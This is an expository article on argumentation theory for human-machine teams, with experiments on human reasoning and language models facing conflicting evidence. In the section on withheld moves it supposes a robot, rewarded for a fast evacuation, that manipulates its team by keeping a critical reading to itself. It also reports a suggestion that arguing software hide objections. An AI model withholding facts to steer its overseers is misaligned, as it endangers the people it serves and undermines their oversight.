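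Dunin-Keplicz and Strachocka also compare policies for following up leads. Under one policy, the group investigates a premise only if nobody has offered any evidence about it, while under another it investigates every premise, including those that already look settled. The first requires less investigation but can miss contradictions. If one robot reports that door 7 is cool, nobody asks for a second reading that might conflict with it. They prove that one of their strategies, which they call open-minded, is sound and complete with respect to the pooled beliefs. Their proof, like Black and Hunter's, assumes that agents do not withhold information and that their beliefs stay fixed during the dialogue, though in a fire beliefs change within minutes.

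### Withheld and strategic moves

Modgil describes a different kind of guarantee, which concerns only what the participants have said in public. A move wins if every attacking reply to it loses, and otherwise it loses. Asking "why?" counts as an attacking reply until the speaker gives a reason, so if the commander asked robot 1 why it thought the stairwell was clear and the robot did not mention the picture, the robot would be losing. Under certain conditions, mainly that the participants make every legal argument the public statements allow ("logically perfect" play), the winning claims are exactly those accepted in an argument graph built from the public statements.

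This guarantee holds even if robot 3 never speaks, so a correct procedure can still give a dangerous answer when a team member keeps a fact private. In that case, the public record contains A, B and C, A is correctly calculated to be the winner, and the team uses the stairwell.

The fire example also shows that a robot can manipulate the team without lying. Suppose a designer has rewarded robot 3 for getting the crew out fast, and the stairwell is the fastest route. The robot can stay silent about its own reading and let the commander discredit robot 2's. Withholding any one of the other three messages would leave the verdict on the stairwell unchanged, so D is the only single message whose absence is dangerous. The rest of the team cannot know this, because only robot 3 knows that D exists.

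People expect this behaviour in some settings, such as a trial. Atkinson and colleagues mention work on the best strategies for opponents who argue before an adjudicator, given what each side wants and what it expects the adjudicator to accept. A lawyer's opponent has an interest in finding what the lawyer leaves out. A robot that reports to a commander usually has no such opponent, so a team has to rely on the design of its members or on someone who asks the right questions.

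### Questions that people and machines can share

An argumentation scheme is a template for a common type of argument, with a list of critical questions for challenging arguments of that type. In the scheme for expert opinion, a claim is plausibly true because an expert in the relevant field asserts it. Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno list six critical questions for this scheme: how credible the source is as an expert, whether the claim is in the source's field, what exactly the source said, whether the source is personally reliable, whether other experts agree, and whether the assertion rests on evidence.

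With small changes, these questions apply to a heat sensor. Asking "Is the source reliable?" leads the commander to C, and asking "Do other sources agree?" leads to D. If someone had asked the second question after C, robot 3 would have had a reason to speak. The list therefore gives some protection against gaps nobody has noticed, because a person can ask a question without knowing the answer.

Modgil discusses a scheme for action: in circumstances S, doing A will have effect E, which achieves goal G and promotes value V. For example, the stairwell is clear (S), so going down it (A) will bring the crew outside in two minutes (E), which completes the evacuation (G) and protects their lives (V). The critical questions include whether S is true and whether A has an undesirable side effect. Because the scheme includes a value, a person can object to what the machine is trying to promote as well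 as to its facts. Modgil hopes that such dialogues will bring human values into decisions that an AI system would otherwise make by single-mindedly pursuing its operator's goal.

A scheme is a form with blanks, so a program can fill it with logical formulas and a person with ordinary sentences, and the same list of questions works for both. Modgil reports that researchers built a dialogue manager of this kind to help clinicians argue about which patients should receive donated organs. They found that Walton's general schemes were often too abstract to guide people writing arguments, so they wrote specialised ones about medical actions and safety.

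Girle, Hitchcock and colleagues, in *Decision Support for Practical Reasoning*, show why it is easier to list the relevant factors in some fields than in others. A doctor choosing a drug has a short list to consider, such as efficacy, side effects, interactions and cost. A teenager deciding what to do after school has no such list, because there is no known limit to what might be relevant. They also note that the published lists of schemes look ad hoc. Two of them omit the common method of weighing pros and cons. Critical questions are therefore useful prompts, but a team that has answered them all may still have missed something.

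Girle and colleagues conclude that practical reasoning is so open-ended that computers should support decisions instead of making them. They want a person to be able to discuss unusual details with the system, supply local information and question the reasons behind its advice. The commander's knowledge of the falling debris is an example of such local information.

### Dialogues between a person and a machine

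People rarely state all their premises. The commander might say only "ignore robot 2, it was hit by debris". Robot 1 could take this to mean that robot 2's heat sensor is broken, or that robot 2 has lost track of where it is. In *A Sound and Complete Dialogue System for Handling Misunderstandings*, Xydis, Hampson and colleagues model dialogues in which the listener fills in a different premise from the one the speaker intended, and give the participants a way to deal with the mismatch.

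In *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, Rago, Li and Toni (2023) design a dialogue between a person and a machine that know different things and disagree about a claim. Each has a private graph of arguments that attack or support one another, and gives each argument an initial strength between 0 and 1. The two take turns adding attacks or supports to a public graph. Each learns what the other adds but decides for itself how much weight to give it. The exchange succeeds when both accept the claim or both reject it.

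One of their worked examples shows that the strongest argument may not be the best one to use. Adapted to the fire team, the example has a robot and a person disagree about whether a corridor is usable. Both know that the corridor may contain smoke, which attacks the claim that it is usable, and that it has a fire door, which supports the claim. The robot also knows that a smoke alarm went off there. The person also knows that fans are running, which attacks the argument about smoke, and that the fire door recently passed inspection, which supports the argument about the door.

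If an argument's attackers outweigh its supporters by x, it loses a fraction x of its initial score. If the supporters outweigh the attackers by x, it gains a fraction x of the distance to 1. The robot gives the claim an initial score of 0.7, the smoke 0.8, the fire door 0.4 and the alarm 0.6. The alarm supports the smoke argument and raises its score to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. The smoke attacks the claim and the door supports it. The smoke outweighs the door by 0.52, so the claim's score falls to 0.7 × 0.48 = 0.336. The robot rejects the claim because this is below 0.5. The person's scores give the claim 0.712, so the person accepts it.

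Suppose both sides have shared the smoke, the door and the alarm, and the person can add one more point. The options are the fans, with a strength of 0.6, and the inspection, with a strength of 0.5, and the robot adopts these numbers. Adding the fans cancels out the alarm and returns the smoke to 0.8, but this raises the claim only to 0.42, which is too low for the robot to accept. Adding the inspection raises the door to 0.7 and the claim to 0.546, so the robot accepts the claim even though the inspection is the weaker point.

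Rago and colleagues tested several ways of choosing arguments in simulations where programs played both the machine and the human, with 1,000 runs for each setting. When the machine gave a single explanation with up to four arguments and the simulated human could not reply, they resolved 13.9 percent of the disagreements. This fell to 8.6 percent when the simulated human was biased against new arguments. When the two took turns but the machine gave the human's arguments no weight, the rate was 18.8 percent. It rose to 42.2 percent when the machine gave those arguments a score of 0.5, and to 55.5 percent when it gave them the full score of 1.

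A disagreement counts as resolved when the two sides agree, regardless of who was right. In the setting with the highest resolution rate, they ended on the machine's original position in only about a fifth of the resolved cases. A robot that believes everything it hears will often agree with its commander, including when the commander is wrong. The simulations suggest that listening matters more for agreement than choosing arguments carefully, since having the machine work out the likely effect of each argument raised the resolution rate only from 42.2 to 48.4 percent. They cannot show which setting leads to better decisions.

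*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) presents a form of dialogue that aims for understanding rather than agreement. A person asks about a decision, and the machine supports it with an argument. Either side may refute what the other has said. A participant with nothing left to ask, support or refute says "understand", which does not imply agreement, and the dialogue ends when the person says it. The person may start with some or no idea of what the machine knows, and learns more through the dialogue.

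Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every such dialogue ends and is successful. Success here means only that the person can derive the machine's decision after adding the machine's arguments to their picture of the machine and removing whatever conflicts with those arguments. The machine could derive the decision from the start, so it always has an argument to pass on. In the paper's worked example, the dialogue counts as a success even though the person's last objection goes unanswered. The update deletes a premise of that objection from the person's picture of the machine.

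If the commander asked robot 2 in such a dialogue why it thought the stairwell was unsafe, the robot would cite its reading. The commander would reply that the sensor was damaged, the robot would have no answer, and both would say "understand". The commander would know why the robot was mistaken, but the robot would still treat its reading as reliable, because nothing in the protocol updates the machine's knowledge. Such a decision is explained but not contestable. The kind of exchange Rago and colleagues describe can change the machine's view, but doesn't guarantee that the change is an improvement.

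These dialogues can also be too long. In computer simulations by Vasileiou, Kumar and their co-authors, a dialogue over a knowledge base of 80,000 formulas took as many as 155 moves. Few people would take part in a dialogue that long, especially in a burning building. In their 2026 paper on decisions that people and AI systems make together, Vasileiou and colleagues still list who should start a dialogue, how to resolve disagreements and when to stop as open problems. The completeness proofs hold only if participants continue until nobody has anything relevant to add. A team that has to stop sooner could use the stability test from the theory of missing information, and end the discussion once no possible message would change the verdict. But the test requires someone to know which messages are possible, and after C only robot 3 knew that there was another reading.

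## Experiments on how people judge conflicting arguments

The 2017 proposal depends on two claims. The first is that people deal with conflicting information largely by arguing. The second is that argument graphs resemble what people do when they argue, since otherwise a machine that computes extensions wouldn't be emulating people. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested both claims on volunteers, with mixed results.

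### Reasoning as a skill for arguing

In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber propose the argumentative theory of reasoning, which holds that people reason to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate the arguments others offer them. The usual view is that reasoning helps individuals learn more and decide better, but people are oddly bad at it if that is its purpose. People depend on what others tell them but may be misled, so it helps listeners to check reasons and speakers to have some to offer. On this theory, a speaker who looks only for points in favour of a position is not malfunctioning, because somebody else will supply the objections.

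If the theory is right, people should reason better when somebody argues back. Much of the evidence comes from the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants choose the cards they must turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7. Many people choose the 4 and leave out the 7, although a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and no letter behind the 4 could.

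Only about 10 percent of people solve the standard version of the Wason selection task alone, according to *Reasoning as a social competence*. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil found that 9 percent of people working alone answered correctly, compared with 70 percent of those who discussed the task in small groups. Later experiments by other researchers found smaller gains, from 9 to 50 percent in one and from 20 to 63 percent in another.

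A group might do better simply because it is more likely to include someone who already knows the answer. If 9 percent of people can solve the task alone and a group succeeds whenever one member can, groups of five would succeed 38 percent of the time and groups of ten only 61 percent. Discussion in the 1998 experiment therefore seems to have produced answers that no member had at the start. The 63 percent result can be explained without this. If 20 percent of people can solve the task alone, groups of four or five would reach 59 to 67 percent just by recognising a correct argument when one member offers it. That is still a useful ability, and an experiment on a different logic puzzle found that the exchange of arguments explained the groups' success better than the members' confidence did.

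The selection task is a poor model of a fire team, though, because participants have all the information they need and none of it conflicts. Anyone who sees the answer can prove it to the others, whereas the commander and the robots could not prove their claims about the stairwell. Discussion also does not always improve reasoning. Moshman later reviewed the evidence and concluded that small groups are sometimes more rational than any of their members and sometimes less, depending on their size, their circumstances and how well they function.

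Critics have also objected to the theory itself. One published reply accepts that reasoning may have evolved for arguing, but says people have since used it for other purposes, such as reflection and weighing the consequences of a decision. If so, we can infer little from its origin about how people now handle conflicting information. Another reply argues that the theory fails to distinguish judging an argument's content from judging its structure. Much of the evidence in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) also consists of reinterpreted earlier findings, which support the theory less strongly than confirmed predictions made in advance would.

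The group experiments make step 4 of the 2017 argument plausible, but they don't test whether people argue as Dung's definitions describe.

### An answered objection still does damage

In Dung's theory, an attacked argument becomes fully acceptable again once something defeats its attacker. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested whether people agree. They approached twenty people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai and gave each of them six short sets of arguments. One set was about a car:

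- A: the battery of Alex's car isn't working, so the car will halt.
- B: someone changed the battery today, so it is working.
- C: the garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery.

The participants rated A's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true) after seeing only A, again after seeing A and B, and again after seeing all three. The average rating was 5.9 for A alone, fell to 4.0 when B appeared, and rose to 5.2 when C appeared. People therefore reinstate arguments only partly, whereas both grounded and preferred semantics give A the same status with B and C present as without them.

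Rahwan and colleagues suggest that one objection makes people think of others. Another possible explanation is that C only partly defeated B. When the researchers asked 18 other people about B's conclusion, the average rating was 5.1 for B alone and 4.1 when C was present, where 4 means "as false as true". On average, readers still gave the objection about even odds after seeing the reply to it, which is a good reason to trust A a little less. An ordinary argument graph cannot record a partly defeated objection, but the probabilistic program in the fire door example could take such a doubtful report into account.

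Twenty people is a small sample, so Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, repeated the experiment online. The 103 people who finished rated A 5.61 on average when it stood alone and 5.21 after B and C were added. The drop is smaller than in Dubai but statistically significant.

They also tested whether the gap comes from the surprise of meeting a new objection. If it did, showing all three arguments at once should have removed the gap, but it remained, and people who saw them together gave A an average rating of 5.12. In another version, participants first read the general rules behind the arguments, such as that a car with a dead battery will halt and that nobody can change a battery when the garage is closed. Knowing where objections might come from should have lowered their first rating and raised their last,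 but both ratings rose and the gap remained.

Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues think some participants may have had a different graph in mind. The designers meant C to attack B and not the reverse. But if a closed garage is a reason to think that nobody changed the battery, a new battery is also a reason to think that somebody opened the garage. If B and C attack each other, every argument in the graph is attacked, so grounded semantics leaves A undecided. A reader who saw the arguments this way and gave A a lower rating would be following the theory. When people's judgments don't match a semantics in an experiment, the cause may be how the sentences were translated into a graph.

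### When the replies contradict each other

The case is harder when two replies defeat the same objection but contradict each other. In one example that Rahwan and colleagues gave to another 47 people, the argument is that Cody does not fly and so cannot escape by flying. The objection is that Cody is a bird. One reply is that Cody is a rabbit, and another is that Cody is a cat. The replies cannot both be true, but either would mean that Cody is not a bird.

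The two rival drugs and the argument for sending the patient home formed the same pattern, which researchers call floating reinstatement. In this pattern, preferred semantics accepts the original argument, but grounded semantics does not.

About half of the 47 people saw cases with two contradictory replies, and the rest saw cases with a single reply. Confidence in the original argument recovered by a similar amount in both groups, even among people who thought the two replies were equally good. This favours preferred semantics over grounded semantics, but with about two dozen people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

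### Three graphs in Luxembourg

A larger study, *Reasoning on conflicting information* (Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues, 2022), compared grounded, preferred and CF2 semantics using the same 130 students at the University of Luxembourg. CF2 can accept arguments that Dung's definitions leave undecided.

CF2 drops Dung's requirement that an accepted set defend all its members. It first divides the graph into components. Two arguments are in the same component if one can follow the attacks from each of them to the other, so arguments in a circle belong together and an argument on no circle is a component by itself. The rule then works through the components in the direction of the attacks:

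1. If a component has no attacks from outside, choose a conflict-free set in it that cannot take in another of its arguments without a conflict.
2. Delete every argument outside the component that a chosen argument attacks.
3. Do the same with the next component, using only the arguments that are left. If the deletions have broken it into smaller components, treat each of these separately.

The arguments for Ajax, Feyenoord and PSV as the best team attack each other in a circle. Suppose that all three also attack an argument B, "no team stands out, so nobody should get the trophy", and that B attacks an argument A, "somebody will get the trophy, so we should book the engraver". Under preferred semantics, the circle leaves all five arguments undecided. Under CF2, a reasoner may choose any one of the clubs, and each choice gives one extension containing the argument for that club. Every choice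 removes B, which leaves A without an attacker, so all three extensions contain A and none contains B.

The argument for PSV attacks the one for Ajax, and a reasoner who has chosen Ajax has no answer to it. CF2 still allows that choice. Whether it should is debatable, since the circle of attacks is a fair reason to think that no team stands out.

Guillaume and colleagues wrote sets of arguments for three graphs, called the chain, the standoff and the triangle here. In the table, an argument is "undecided" if a semantics neither accepts it in every extension nor rejects it in every extension.

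| Graph | Attacks | Students | Grounded | Preferred | CF2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | C on B, B on A | 45 | accept A and C, reject B | same | same |
| Standoff | C and D on each other and on B, B on A | 60 | all undecided | accept A, reject B, others undecided | same as preferred |
| Triangle | C, D and E in a circle and all on B, B on A | 25 | all undecided | all undecided | accept A, reject B, others undecided |

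The arguments resembled ones from real sources. In one unresolved conflict, an encyclopedia says that amylase is an enzyme, a later article says it is not, and two even later studies correct the article but disagree about whether the enzyme is biologically active.

The students worked in groups of three to five. Each student first drew the attacks as arrows alone, then agreed on a drawing with the group, and then gave a final individual drawing. They then marked each argument "accept", "reject" or "undecided" in the same three stages. They drew 64 percent of the attacks the designers had intended when working alone and 80 percent after discussion. They rarely drew attacks the designers had not intended.

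The next table gives the percentage of accept, reject and undecided answers that matched each semantics. Guessing would match 33 percent.

| Answers | Grounded | Preferred | CF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First individual answers | 44.4 | 57.8 | 59.6 |
| Group answers | 49.4 | 68.6 | 73.6 |
| Final individual answers | 49.2 | 68.0 | 72.4 |

These percentages are based on 500 final judgments, since 45 students judged three arguments each, 60 judged four and 25 judged five. Grounded and preferred semantics differ on only 120 of them, the judgments of A and B in the standoff. Preferred semantics matched 94 more answers than grounded semantics, so it must have matched at least 94 of those 120, or 78 percent. This is strong evidence that people accept a conclusion that holds whichever way a dispute goes, and it agrees with the result from Dubai.

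The evidence for CF2 over preferred semantics is much weaker. The two differ only on A and B in the triangle, so the comparison rests on 50 judgments from 25 students. Of the final answers, 28 fitted CF2, 6 fitted preferred semantics and 16 fitted neither. These answers are not independent, because the students had discussed the question in five groups and some may have gone along with the majority. All 25 students also saw the same set of arguments, because the researchers managed to write only one set that suited this graph.

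That set had a flaw that affects the comparison. The designers meant B to attack A but not the reverse, and their only reason was that B cited more recent publications. More than half of the students also drew an arrow from A back to B. With that arrow, A defends itself against B, so {A} becomes the only preferred extension. Preferred semantics then accepts A, rejects B and leaves the rest undecided, exactly as CF2 does. When Guillaume and colleagues applied the semantics to each student's own drawing, preferred semantics matched 63.4 percent of the final answers and CF2 matched 63.6 percent. They reply that students may not have used their drawings when judging, because both semantics predicted the answers better from the intended graph than from the drawings. The result for the triangle therefore remains uncertain.

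The instructions also shaped the answers. Students learned from examples to reject an argument if another gave a reason to reject it, and to mark two arguments undecided if they attacked each other equally. The experiment therefore shows how people extend such rules to harder cases, not whether they would have come up with the rules themselves. To discourage guessing, the researchers also told students that each set had one correct response. This was not true of the standoff or the triangle, and being told it may have made students less likely to choose "undecided", which would bias the results against grounded semantics.

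### Harder graphs and cautious people

Grounded semantics did much better in an experiment on more complicated graphs. *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019) asked 61 students to imagine looking for treasure on an island where some islanders lie. In a typical argument, Greg says that Hans is not trustworthy and that there is treasure in front of the well, so we should ignore Hans and dig there. The story kept out background knowledge, and distrust of a source creates a clear one-way attack. The students judged twelve graphs of three to eight arguments, each also shown as a diagram. Each student again answered alone, discussed the arguments with others and then gave a second answer.

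CF2 matched 75.5 percent of the final answers, grounded semantics 75.0 percent and preferred semantics 68.4 percent. The difference between CF2 and grounded semantics was not significant. Grounded semantics left 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so a student could match it almost perfectly by ticking "undecided" whenever there was some reason for doubt.

Cramer and Guillaume set aside 12 students who often gave incoherent answers, such as accepting both an argument and its attacker. Apart from occasional incoherent answers, 22 of the other 49 gave only answers that fitted grounded semantics. Among the remaining 27, CF2 matched 79.8 percent of answers, preferred semantics 73.7 percent and grounded semantics 73.1 percent. The lower score for grounded semantics is unsurprising because the researchers selected these students for departing from it, so the comparison between CF2 and preferred semantics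 is more informative.

CF2 failed on one of the graphs, in which six arguments attack each other in a ring. CF2 lets a reasoner accept just two arguments on opposite sides of the ring, while preferred semantics requires accepting every other argument. Cramer and van der Torre (2023), in *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments*, report that only 33 percent of the 27 students' judgments on this graph fitted CF2, while 60 percent fitted preferred semantics and several others. They define a new semantics, SCF2, that behaves like CF2 on circles of three and like preferred semantics on the ring. It fits the island data slightly better than CF2, but not significantly so. Because they designed SCF2 with these results in mind, it still needs a test on new participants.

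People do not seem to follow any single semantics. When a graph gets complicated, some become cautious and others keep looking for conclusions. Other experiments suggest that people use more than the structure of attacks to judge arguments. Ariel Rosenfeld and Sarit Kraus had people choose what to say next in a conversation, and found that whether a semantics accepted an argument predicted their choices poorly. The argument's relevance to the topic and to the last remark predicted them much better. Sylwia Polberg and Anthony Hunter found that people interpreted the same arguments and relations differently, partly because of what they already knew.

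### Which arguments people offer

A machine in a team must also explain its conclusions, and researchers have compared the formal definitions with people's choices here too. In *Empirically Testing Explanation Preferences in Computational Argumentation*, Scheffers, Bex and Brinkhuis (2026) gave 301 people from 42 countries short scenarios. Each scenario had a claim that participants were told to assume was true, several objections to it and several possible replies. The participants chose one or more replies to explain the claim.

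In one scenario a witness, Jessie, saw Stephen at a crime scene. There are two objections: Stephen's father says that they were having dinner together, and Stephen says he has never been there. The possible replies are:

- E: the father is forgetful, which answers only the father.
- G: a photograph shows Stephen at the scene two years ago, which answers only Stephen.
- F: neither of them is a reliable witness, which answers both.
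- I: somebody used Jessie's credit card nearby, which answers neither.

Researchers call an explanation sufficient if it contains only relevant replies and they together answer every objection. Here F alone is sufficient, and so are E and G together. Of the 15 possible selections, five are sufficient. A larger version of the graph adds a third objection, which only a further reply, H, can answer. The shortest sufficient explanation is then F with H.

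Each participant explained eight scenarios, four with each graph. On the smaller graph, 50.9 percent of the explanations were sufficient, compared with the 33 percent expected from choosing at random among the 15 possible selections. On the larger graph, 17.7 percent were sufficient, which was not significantly different from the 16 percent expected at random. Most explanations consisted of a single argument (62 percent on the smaller graph and 53 percent on the larger), and 92 participants never chose more than one. After the researchers controlled for this preference for short explanations, participants chose sufficient explanations more often than chance on both graphs.

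The participants picked the irrelevant reply alone only 7 percent of the time on the smaller graph and 4 percent on the larger, so they were not choosing carelessly. When they gave a single reply on the larger graph, they most often chose F, which answers two objections, followed by H, which answers the objection that no other reply covers. But about four in five explanations on the larger graph left at least one objection unanswered.

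This may be reasonable in ordinary conversation, where a speaker gives the best reason and waits to see whether the listener wants more. The experiment had no listener and no experts, and its stakes were low. Scheffers and colleagues expect that people might want longer explanations when a decision matters more. They suggest new definitions that allow partial explanations without giving up formal correctness. In a team, a machine could perhaps give its strongest reply first and the others if somebody asks.

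### What "emulate" should mean

Atkinson and colleagues want a machine that "somehow emulates" the way people handle conflicting information. This could mean that the machine should reach the same verdicts as people, or that it should reason well in a way people can take part in.

Copying people's verdicts can lead a machine into errors. Cramer and Guillaume note that CF2, which predicted people's answers best on most of their graphs, violates closure when the arguments come from a system such as ASPIC+. A machine that used it could make the same kind of mistake as the program that called John both married and a bachelor. A machine that copied the Dubai ratings would lose confidence in a claim whenever someone raised an objection, even if the reply fully answered it, so anyone could weaken a sound conclusion by raising enough bad objections.

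A machine might also use what psychologists know about people to influence them. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that software that argues with users may do better to avoid a discussion that would reveal an objection, even when it has an answer. This advice makes sense for selling, but in the fire team it would have robot 1 recommend the stairwell without mentioning that a camera cannot see heat behind a door.

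Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues object more generally to inferring how people should argue from how they do argue. People reason poorly with probabilities, but nobody concludes that probability theory is wrong. Likewise, even if most students' answers agree with preferred semantics, that doesn't show it is the right semantics for a doctor or a fire commander. The experiments on argument graphs could not show this either, because they measured how closely people's answers matched a theory, not whether the answers were true. The treasure island scenario, for example, had no real treasure against which to check the answers.

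Prakken, a co-author of the 2017 review, has proposed a weaker role for such evidence. A standard of good reasoning should use concepts that come naturally to people and are not too hard to follow, but people may still reason wrongly by that standard. The experiments support this view better than they support any particular semantics. Students with no training in the field needed only brief instructions to draw attacks between arguments, and after discussion they mostly drew what the designers had intended. If the reason for machines to argue as people do is to let their human partners follow and dispute what they say, then people and machines need to share the notions of an argument, an objection and a reply, but they need not reach the same verdict on every graph.

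The same experiments suggest that a machine could be better than people at finding attacks and unanswered objections. In Luxembourg, individuals missed about a third of the attacks between arguments, and on the larger of the two graphs used by Scheffers and colleagues, most explanations left an objection unanswered. A program with a complete graph would find them all, and could tell the commander that nobody has yet replied to the reading from behind door 7. Only experiments that score the resulting decisions can show whether such a reminder helps.

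It is also unclear how much of this depends on argument graphs in particular. In *Computational Argumentation and Cognition*, Dietz, Kakas and Michael (2021) assume that argumentation is native to human reasoning, but they list as an open question whether that makes it necessary for building AI systems. The experiments in Dubai, Luxembourg and on the island compared one semantics with another, but did not test whether a probabilistic model would have predicted the same people's answers as well or better. The incomplete recovery of A's rating is the kind of result such a model would predict.

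## Tests of language models on conflicting and missing information

Language models contain no argument graph and no argumentation semantics, but they were trained on text full of people arguing and may have learned to argue from it. If so, there is much less reason to build formal argumentation into AI systems in human-machine teams.

An AI team member that receives conflicting reports has to notice the conflict, tell the others and weigh the sources. If facts are missing, it has to ask for them or hold back, and if someone objects, it has to distinguish a good reason from mere insistence. Researchers tested all of these abilities in 2026, mostly in separate experiments.

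### How often sources disagree

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) report in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* that about a quarter of ordinary factual questions lead to search results that disagree. They collected up to ten Google results for each of 1,510 questions that earlier researchers had labelled unambiguous. Paid annotators then read the results one at a time and judged whether they gave more than one answer. For example, the results gave July 2011, June 2003 and the end of the 2010s as release dates for Kendrick Lamar's first album.

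Later papers sometimes overstate the figure. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as the original study, describes it as the share of questions that retrieve contradictory evidence. The original study counted any difference between answers, which it called a looser test than contradiction, and had only one annotator judge each question. The rate also varies by type of question, from about 20 percent for those beginning with "who" to almost 40 percent for those beginning with "how".

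When the results disagreed, annotators most often chose the answer that most results supported, then considered which source they trusted and what they already knew. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Sonnet and Phi-3 Medium gave exactly the right answer 9 to 17 percentage points less often on questions with conflicting results than on the others. Telling the models to follow the majority raised or lowered their scores by only about two points.

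### Noticing a conflict and reporting it

Newer models can spot a conflict when a program prompts them to look for one. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues assembled 2,293 claims with accompanying documents, and in 1,280 cases at least one document supported the claim and another contradicted it. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each claim with one document at a time and classified 93 percent of the cases correctly.

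Models are much worse at mentioning conflicts in what they write. The same researchers gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B conflicting passages on contested subjects, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, and asked for a three-paragraph report. Between 51 and 54 percent of the claims in each model's reports were supported by one passage and contradicted by another. Asking the models to be cautious and acknowledge disagreement lowered this share by less than two percentage points, and a longer list of rules raised it to 56 percent for Qwen3. The measure probably exaggerates the problem, because it can count "one source reports X" and "another reports Y" as two one-sided claims even when the report as a whole is balanced.

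Listing the conflicts explicitly helped more. In another test, models answered multiple-choice questions from search results, and a program then had each model check every claim against every document and reconsider its answer in light of the conflicts. Where this check found conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4.1 Mini corrected 16 of 43 wrong answers and changed 8 of 207 right ones to wrong ones. The models could therefore use conflicts to correct some of their answers, but they did not do so until the program had them check for conflicts.

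A model may also have learned conflicting accounts from its training data rather than from documents supplied with the question. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which sources disagree. For example, one website gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910, and another gives 27 August. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52 percent of the questions and only one for 45 percent. A user who receives only one date can't tell from the answer that sources disagree. Models gave both accounts more often when the rarer one appeared in more documents. The test did not score which account a model treated as more likely.

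### Weighing the sources

A researcher can test only how a model weighs evidence by warning it that the evidence may conflict. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with twelve models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*. Each of the 802 questions came with a text passage and entries from a knowledge graph, a database of facts such as "Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City". GPT-5.1 gave exactly the right answer to 87 percent of the questions when both sources were correct, 52 percent when the researchers made the text false, and 32 percent when they made the database entries false.

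The evidence doesn't indicate which source is false, so a model can only rely on what it remembers. In one case, GPT-4o answered that Nixon had died in "Los Angeles, New York City". This answer fairly reports the evidence, but exact-match scoring counts it as wrong.

The reasons the models gave are more worrying. Asked to reason step by step about Nixon, GPT-4o wrongly chose Los Angeles, explaining that the passage was more detailed than the database entry. Zhao and colleagues often found models justifying their choices this way, although a long passage is no more likely to be true than a short entry. They then had models list every candidate answer with a short explanation before choosing, which is a simple form of arguing. For GPT-4o, this raised the share of exact answers from 33 to 43 percent when the database was wrong, but lowered it from 47 to 42 percent when the text was wrong.

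*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conflicts where it was possible to tell which source was better. The models saw a series of measurements and a written summary that pointed to opposite predictions about whether a risk would be high or low. In one setting, the correct source was more recent. In another, the wrong source had half its values missing or a note that its observations were incomplete or corrupted. In a third, a forecasting tool contradicted the data it had supposedly analysed.

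The models followed the more recent source fairly consistently but responded less to signs that a source was unreliable. They also relied too heavily on the tool. When the correct data came before the forecast, some Qwen3 and Gemma models got nearly every case wrong. The source that came last in the prompt usually had more influence. In an argument graph, the order would make no difference, and the note about corrupted data would be an undercutting attack. Carletti and colleagues tested only seven open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters. They also read each prediction from the probabilities of the options A and B, so the models could not reason first or mention the conflict.

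A model can also give too much weight to its own earlier reasoning. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) had models reason from one version of a passage, then replaced it with a version that supported a different answer, such as a different birthplace for the comedian Jimmy Fallon. When a model continued from its own reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer, it repeated the outdated conclusion in 66 to 87 percent of cases. When three of the models received the same trace and evidence in a new request, they followed the current evidence 30 to 61 percentage points more often. In two of the three, most of the improvement came from putting the evidence after the trace.

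Instructing Qwen3-14B to check the reasoning trace against the evidence did not help. When the two conflicted, the model followed the evidence 13 percent of the time with the instruction and 14 percent without it. Having the model reason again from the current evidence raised the figure to 87 percent. The AGM reasoner had the same fault with the broken sensor, and the remedy is the same. If a commander corrects a fact halfway through a robot's task, the robot would likewise need to reason again from the current evidence.

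### Asking, abstaining or guessing

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, tested whether models stop asking questions at the right point, using a standard close to stability. Each of their 5,251 problems leaves out one or more facts, which the model can ask for one at a time. For example, an animal that can swim may be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. The model can stop if it learns that the animal has gills, but otherwise it must also ask whether the animal lays eggs and whether it has feathers.

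The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, recognised that information was missing but underestimated how much. In logic problems with two missing facts, they guessed too few about four times as often as too many. They often stopped asking questions before the answer was certain, and telling them how many facts were missing helped only slightly. They solved the logic problems when the researchers supplied the missing facts, so their weakness was in asking for them. The Dutch police program avoids this problem only because somebody has written out its rules and possible questions.

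Scoring only final answers can make a model look better at gathering information than it is, because the model can guess correctly without the missing information. On an older medical benchmark, a model with 30 billion parameters chose the correct answer in 60 to 70 percent of cases from the incomplete information it started with.

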